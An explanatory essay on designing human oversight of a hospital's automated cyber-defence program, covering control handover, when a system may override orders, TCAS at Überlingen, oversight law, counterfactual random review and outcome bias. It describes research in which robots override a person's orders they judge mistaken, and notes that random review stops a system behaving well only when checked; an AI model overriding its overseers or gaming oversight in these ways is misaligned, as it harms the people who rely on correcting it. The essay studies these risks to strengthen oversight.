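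| Approach | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Switching, with a memory of when errors happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | n/a |
| Person always in control | n/a | −96.0 |

Switching control between the person and the system with a memory worked better than leaving either in charge throughout. But when the person started in control, switching without the memory did worse than never switching. A hospital that moved control back and forth on weak evidence might be better off leaving it with the analyst.

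When the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the share of time the person was in control fell from 76% to 14% if the AI started in control, and from nearly 100% to 19% if the person did. Errors increased and the final quality of the project fell. Stronger clustering of errors raised the person's share. With the AI starting in control, that share was 1% when errors had half the normal tendency to cause more errors, 46% at the normal level and 74% at one and a half times that level.

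These percentages apply only to the simulation, but any system that weighs supervision against its cost will depend on the figure someone enters for an analyst's hour. At the hospital, that figure may come from finance staff who wouldn't know they were deciding how often a person checks the program. The board should approve that figure along with *B*.

### Orders that look like mistakes

Once a person has control, she may give a bad order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples with a self-driving car. If the owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in snow, it should let her. But it shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

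In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step. Only she knows what she wants, and her orders are usually good but sometimes mistaken. An obedient robot follows each order. The alternative is a robot that uses all her orders so far to estimate how much she cares about each feature of an outcome, then takes the best action by that estimate, even if she ordered something else.

Milli and colleagues prove that the second robot, if it makes the best use of what it knows and has the right kind of model of her, does at least as well on average as the obedient one at every step, and better if she sometimes errs. Her occasional mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders, so the robot can learn to recognise an order that doesn't fit the rest. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain over the obedient one by overriding her, although it also takes longer to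 learn what she wants.

The proof depends on the robot having the right list of features. Suppose the hospital's program accounts only for breaches and outages. There is a 5% chance of a breach and *B* is 1,000, so waiting does 50 minutes of harm on average, while isolating the server does 20. The analyst orders the program to wait. The program classes her order as a mistake and isolates the server. But she knew that a surgeon was using scans stored there, which made the outage as bad as 200 minutes. Overriding her therefore did 150 minutes more harm than waiting would have done on average.

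In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

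They also found a way for the robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a standard learning method given only that order would choose to follow it. If the list is complete, the method should nearly always follow the order. If it often doesn't, the person is probably responding to something the robot can't represent, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

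Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err towards obedience. They don't discuss another reason for caution, which is that each step in their simulations was independent of the next. Wrongly overriding an order therefore did harm only at that step, whereas on a hospital network one bad action can change every later choice.

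The program should also treat an order to stop differently from an order to act. If the analyst tells it to wipe a server and this looks like a mistake, it can ask her to confirm, which takes a few seconds. But it should obey an order to stop at once wherever stopping is safe, because she cannot rely on a stop order that the program may question. The designers should list the exceptions beforehand.

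### Two instructions over Überlingen

A rule to obey instructions doesn't settle what to do when two authorities give conflicting ones. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. About 43 seconds before they collided, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the airliner to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance system on board the aircraft, TCAS, told the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

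The controller was working alone, did not know what instructions TCAS had given, and repeated his own. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the rules on TCAS from regulators, airlines and the manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory. So the airliner's crew had about half a minute to work out which instruction took priority. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided the year before the accident, after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

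International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over.

For those few seconds, people have put a machine above a human expert, with good reason. The TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends, and the controller can't see which crew has been told to do which. A controller with better judgement would not have solved the problem at Überlingen, since an order that is sensible on its own becomes dangerous if the other aircraft is following a different plan.

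The hospital can write a similar rule. During an operation, the surgical team's request to keep the theatre server connected could take priority over everyone else's instructions. At all other times, the analyst's stop command could take priority over the program's decisions, and those decisions could take priority over the demands of a ward manager who phones to get a server back. Staff need to know these priorities before an alarm, and each of them should be able to see what the others have told the program to do.

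### The faster opponent

Some people argue that any human check gives the advantage to an opponent who has none. Suppose an intruder's software reaches a new server every 10 seconds. A program that isolates a server within 2 seconds traps the intruder on the first server. If isolation takes 13 seconds because an analyst has to approve it, the intruder has always moved on by the time the server goes offline. Military planners make the same argument about missiles and swarms of drones.

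The argument is convincing for reversible defensive actions, which is why the hospital lets its program isolate servers first and has the analyst correct it afterwards. It is much weaker for other actions. If the program could attack the computer that an intrusion seems to come from, it might disable another hospital's server that the intruder had taken over. Waiting for approval before such an attack does little harm, because isolating the hospital's own server has already contained the intrusion.

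Speed can also help the attacker, although the case for speed usually assumes that the fast response is the right one. Someone who learns what makes the program isolate a server can imitate that trigger 30 times a day and cause ten hours of outages without breaking in. When both sides use fast automatic systems, each system may treat the other's precautions as an attack and respond before anyone on either side understands what happened.

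These replies don't refute the argument, because an opponent may accept risks that a hospital or a democratic army will not, and may sometimes win because of it. But they show that the argument supports removing people from particular actions, not from the whole system. Human hesitation is sometimes the only sign that a person has noticed something the program missed, and Crick notes the broader danger that institutions may come to treat it as a defect to design away.

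### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It also calls for several of the controls described above. A weapon should complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it should end the engagement or request the operator's input before continuing. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it must not pick new targets by itself.

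The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so it already makes some allowance for speed. It does not cover cyber capabilities. Its wording may change after the review the White House ordered in 2026.

The UK's policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A witness before a parliamentary committee thought the idea was promising but needed working out.

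Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk, for example. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy.

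The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest for many of them, so an organisation needs to check which date applies to its system. The Act excludes military uses. Article 14 would probably not cover the hospital's defence program either, because the Act's introductory text says that components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The US and European rules therefore both leave out much of the software that acts fastest.

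The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights, recommended one. In a passage that Crick quotes, the committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement in automated decisions about people. The reviewer has to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wants the government to write this into data protection rules and to give the people affected enough information to challenge a decision.

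These recommendations are not law. The government replied after its two-month deadline. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government did not commit to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body, and said it would keep the current framework under review.

Crick adds that the reviewer must have the permission and the practical power to act on her judgement in the time available. For fast systems, this condition matters more than anything in the committee's test. The analyst with 12 seconds to do a 13-second job could be fully informed and independent and still not meet it. Crick also cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green found that these policies often assume people can do things that, according to the evidence, people cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about a flawed system.

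An organisation can test whether it meets Crick's condition without waiting for a law. The hospital could trigger a false isolation on a spare server one night, without warning the analyst, and time how long someone takes to stop the program and reconnect the server. If that takes 20 minutes, the hospital should set its caps and safe defaults on the assumption that the program can run unsupervised for that long.

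## Reviewing past decisions and revising the settings

An analyst who can't stop the program within 12 seconds can still spend 20 minutes the next morning working out whether it did the right thing. Her review comes too late for that alarm, but it can improve how the program handles later ones. She can make mistakes here too, partly because by morning she usually knows how things turned out.

### Asking a person about a few decisions at random

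In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes one way to use such reviews. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction, whether or not it consults anyone. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, 0.001% in his example, it also sends someone the details and asks what it should do.

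The reviewer can take hours to answer, because the system doesn't wait. Her answer shows whether the prediction was right and helps improve later ones. One reviewer can therefore oversee many fast machines, and a committee could do so just as well. Reviewers can also consider things the score leaves out, such as a surgeon's need for the scans on a server.

Christiano argues against reducing the share of consultations to zero because people forget how to do a job they never do, and most systems need some real answers to learn from. The right share depends on the number of decisions. The hospital gets about 1,000 alarms a year, so consulting someone on 0.001% of them would mean one review a century, while 10% would mean about two a week. Hospitals that use the same program could pool their reviews and each do fewer.

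The decisions to be reviewed have to be chosen at random. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if they are chosen after the system has made them, and the system can't predict which ones will be chosen, the reviewed decisions can't differ noticeably from the others. The system therefore can't behave well only when someone is going to check.

### How well can a system predict a person?

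Christiano argues that a system that predicted people almost perfectly could do better than a person supervising in real time, because it would act on her considered answer instead of her hurried one. A weaker system would make mistakes that she would have caught.

Studies of how well AI models predict survey answers are not very encouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave models 2,058 Americans' answers to hundreds of questions and had the models predict their answers to others. The predictions were 71.7% accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for close answers. Random guesses scored 59.2%, and people who answered the same questions again some weeks later matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time.

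Much of that accuracy may come from knowing what people in general would say. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from the same group. Models were 74.8% accurate when given a person's full set of answers, 74.6% when given only basic facts such as age and education, and 73.4% when given nothing about the person. Newer models may do better, but *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual.

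The hospital's program would have an easier task, since it could learn from the analyst's verdicts on hundreds of similar alarms. Christiano suggests a way to check whether it has learned enough. The hospital could take 100 recorded alarms, have an analyst decide each one in 12 seconds, and have a panel decide the same alarms with no time limit. If the program agreed with the panel on 90 alarms and the analyst agreed with the panel on 80, the program would be a better guide to what careful people want than the analyst is under time pressure. The hospital should still review the program's ten errors, because one of them could be worse than all 20 of the analyst's.

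Even a good predictor leaves two problems. First, if the draw picks an urgent alarm, the program still has to act before anyone answers. A review can't undo an irreversible mistake, so the hospital still needs its limits and caps. Second, some decisions may be too complex for people to judge, however much time they have. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a summary of Christiano's research project, lists this among the challenges he planned to study.

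### What 300 clean reviews can show

If the analyst reviews 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The arithmetic is the same as for the simulated alarms before launch.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a general version of this rule to surgeons who report no complications. After *n* cases without a bad event, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, if *n* is more than 30. The table applies the rule to the hospital.

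| Error rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Work at 20 minutes each | Time to collect that many alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 100 hours | About 4 months |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 hours | 3 years |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 100,000 hours | 300 years |

These are the best possible results. A single error in 300 reviews raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the analyst notices only 70% of errors, the limit is 1.4% even when the analyst finds none. After a major update to the program, the count has to start again because the old reviews describe a different program.

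A random sample of decisions can miss the cases that matter most. If two alarms a year concern the theatre server during surgery, a 10% sample has an 81% chance of including neither. The hospital should also review every alarm of that kind and every action that came close to a hard limit. It should exclude these extra reviews from the overall error rate because these cases are not typical.

Nobody can collect 300,000 reviews to rule out a disaster, so the hospital has to look for the risk of one in other ways. It can repeat the targeted tests it ran before switching the program on, and it can collect reports of near misses, which are events that could easily have caused serious harm. Suppose the program isolates the drug-chart server while the backup server is down for maintenance, and a nurse happens to have a printed copy of the charts. No patient comes to harm, and the log shows an ordinary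 20-minute outage. The nurse's report may be the only sign that the program doesn't check whether the backup is running first. These reports don't give an error rate, because people report only what they notice. People will also stop reporting if managers punish them for it.

### Judging a decision by how it ended

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well, even when the result was due to luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the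 doctor had the same information in both versions.

Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said it shouldn't, but they had shown the bias too.

The effect also appears in a much larger sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 said the outcome shouldn't count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success, 1.71 compared with 0.96. Nobody rated the case without an ending, so the study can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

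Knowing the outcome can bias professional reviewers too. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands marked diagnostic decisions out of 10. The written cases differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, and a mark of 5 or below meant the trainee's performance was insufficient. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, a study of doctors in acute care, suggests that the bias may be worse with real files, because a reviewer who knows the patient did badly can search them for warning signs.

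The choice of which cases to review can add to the problem. Baron and Hershey observe that people rarely investigate a decision that turned out well. If the hospital reviews only the alarms where the program waited and a breach followed, nearly every verdict will push the program towards isolating servers sooner, even if waiting was usually right.

### Keeping the ending out of the file

To prevent this, someone other than the reviewer should prepare each file. It should contain the information the program had when it acted, including the traffic, the estimated chance of a breach, the time of day and who was using the server, but nothing about what happened later. The reviewer should not see what the program did until she has written down her own choice and reasons, because she may otherwise go along with the program's choice.

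*Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes a precedent from medical teaching, in which neither the teachers nor the students knew in advance how the cases they discussed had ended. Hiding the ending is harder after a breach that everyone at work is talking about. The hospital could send the case to reviewers at another hospital, mixed with similar cases that ended well.

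Once the reviewer has committed herself, the outcome is useful for checking the program's estimates. Suppose the program gave each of 200 alarms a 5% chance of being a real intrusion. About ten should turn out to be real. If staff find 30, the true chance for alarms like these is nearer 15%, and the designers should correct the estimate. They should not change *B*, because Baron and Hershey point out that people can learn about probabilities from an outcome, but not about a decision-maker's values.

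### Changing a weight or a limit

Only people with authority over the matter a setting governs should be allowed to change it. At the hospital, that could work as follows.

| Setting | Who may change it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated chance of a breach | The security team | A comparison with what staff found after earlier alarms |
| *B*, between 400 and 2,000 | The head of IT | A replay of recorded alarms and a written reason |
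| The permitted range for *B*, or the ban on isolating the theatre server during surgery | The board | The same replay, and the views of the wards, surgeons and patients |
| A temporary cut in what the program may do alone | The analyst on duty | Nothing, but the cut ends after 24 hours unless the head of IT renews it |

A replay runs the new setting on old alarms and shows what would have changed. Suppose the head of IT wants to raise *B* from 1,000 to 1,500. Last year, 60 alarms fell between the old threshold of 2% and the new one of 1.3%, with an average breach risk of 1.6%. The new setting would have isolated 60 more servers, causing 1,200 more minutes of outage, and would have prevented about one breach (60 × 0.016 = 0.96). It is much easier for her to judge whether preventing one breach is worth 20 hours of outages than whether *B* should be 1,000 or 1,500.

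A replay can't show how an intruder would have responded to the new setting. It also relies on the estimated probabilities, since nobody knows what an intruder would have done on a server that the program isolated. If the change looks good, the hospital can run the new version for a month without letting it act, and have reviewers check the alarms that the two versions would handle differently. The hospital should also keep the old setting so staff can restore it quickly.

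### Has she changed her mind, or has there been an accident?

The pressure to change a setting is greatest just after something has gone wrong, which is a poor time to judge it. Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* describes a study of more than 20,000 professional basketball games. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, although teams that lost by one point did about as well in their next five games as teams that won by one. According to *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, this was true even when the team had been expected to lose. BYU News reports that the economists who ran the study estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

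They also found that coaches changed too little after narrow wins. The hospital should therefore review its settings on fixed dates and look at lucky escapes as closely as accidents.

After a breach, the head of IT should first check whether her settings made one likely. If a replay shows that they accept about two breaches a year on average, the chance of at least one in any year is 86%, and the chance of four or more is 14%. One breach is then no evidence that anything is wrong with the program. People may still think something is wrong. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that they can lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make only a few errors.

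She may still feel that she set *B* too low. She can test this by repeating the comparisons she used to choose it, once soon after the breach and again three months later. If her *B* jumps from 1,000 to 3,000 and then falls back to 1,100, she was probably reacting to the accident. If it stays near 3,000, she should be able to say what she has learned. Perhaps she had never considered that some patients would stop telling their doctors about mental illness after a leak. This would be a good reason to change *B* even if the breach had happened at another hospital. Since 3,000 is outside the permitted range, she would have to persuade the board to allow it.

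The later answer may be wrong, because people can also forget how bad a breach was. Waiting three months would be reckless if the breach exposed a fault in the program, so the hospital should fix faults at once and use the temporary cut in the meantime.

### The nearest person gets the blame

When a fast system fails, people usually blame the operator first. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that this protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator. Automation spreads control among designers, managers, regulators and operators, but responsibility tends to stay with the operator. For example, US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does.

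One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running, but newspaper headlines blamed human error.

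In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They pulled the nose up when they needed to lower it. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, then sounded again each time a pilot began to correct the angle. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and was starting to replace the part, but US news reports focused on the pilots.

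Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, whether or not people can use that time. If they can't, the autopilot has still officially worked, so the failure is attributed to the pilot. A supplier could blame the hospital's analyst in the same way if its program had given the analyst 12 seconds' notice.

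Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, and she accepts that the operators made real mistakes. The operator also doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Most accidents make headlines before the cause is known, but Elish notes that in this case investigators had months to trace the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it.

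Good records can make up some of that time, if the hospital starts keeping them before anything goes wrong.

| Question after a failure | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Who chose this behaviour? | Each setting's value, date and reasons, who approved it and who objected |
| Did the program follow its settings? | The version running, the data it had, its estimates and the options it rejected |
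| Could the analyst have prevented the harm? | When the alarm reached her, what the screen showed, what she had authority to do and how long people took in unannounced drills |
| Had anyone warned of this? | Failed tests, blind reviews and near-miss reports, with the names of those who received them |

Managers could also use records to protect themselves, for example by logging every alarm as "sent to analyst". The hospital should therefore record whether the analyst had enough time to act, and store the logs where neither the IT department nor the supplier can edit them.

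Suppose the program waits on an alarm with a 1.5% chance of a breach, and an intruder copies patient records. According to the log, the analyst had 12 seconds and needed 13, so she could not have prevented it. The program followed its settings, since with a *B* of 1,000 it isolates a server only when the chance of a breach is 2% or more. The head of IT, who chose that value, and the board, which permitted it, are therefore responsible for the decision to wait. They owe the patients an explanation, but they may not have done anything wrong, since a 1.5% risk leads to a breach about once in 67 such alarms. Whether they were at fault depends on what they knew when they chose the setting. If ward staff had reported three similar near misses and nobody on the board had read the reports, the board should have known better.
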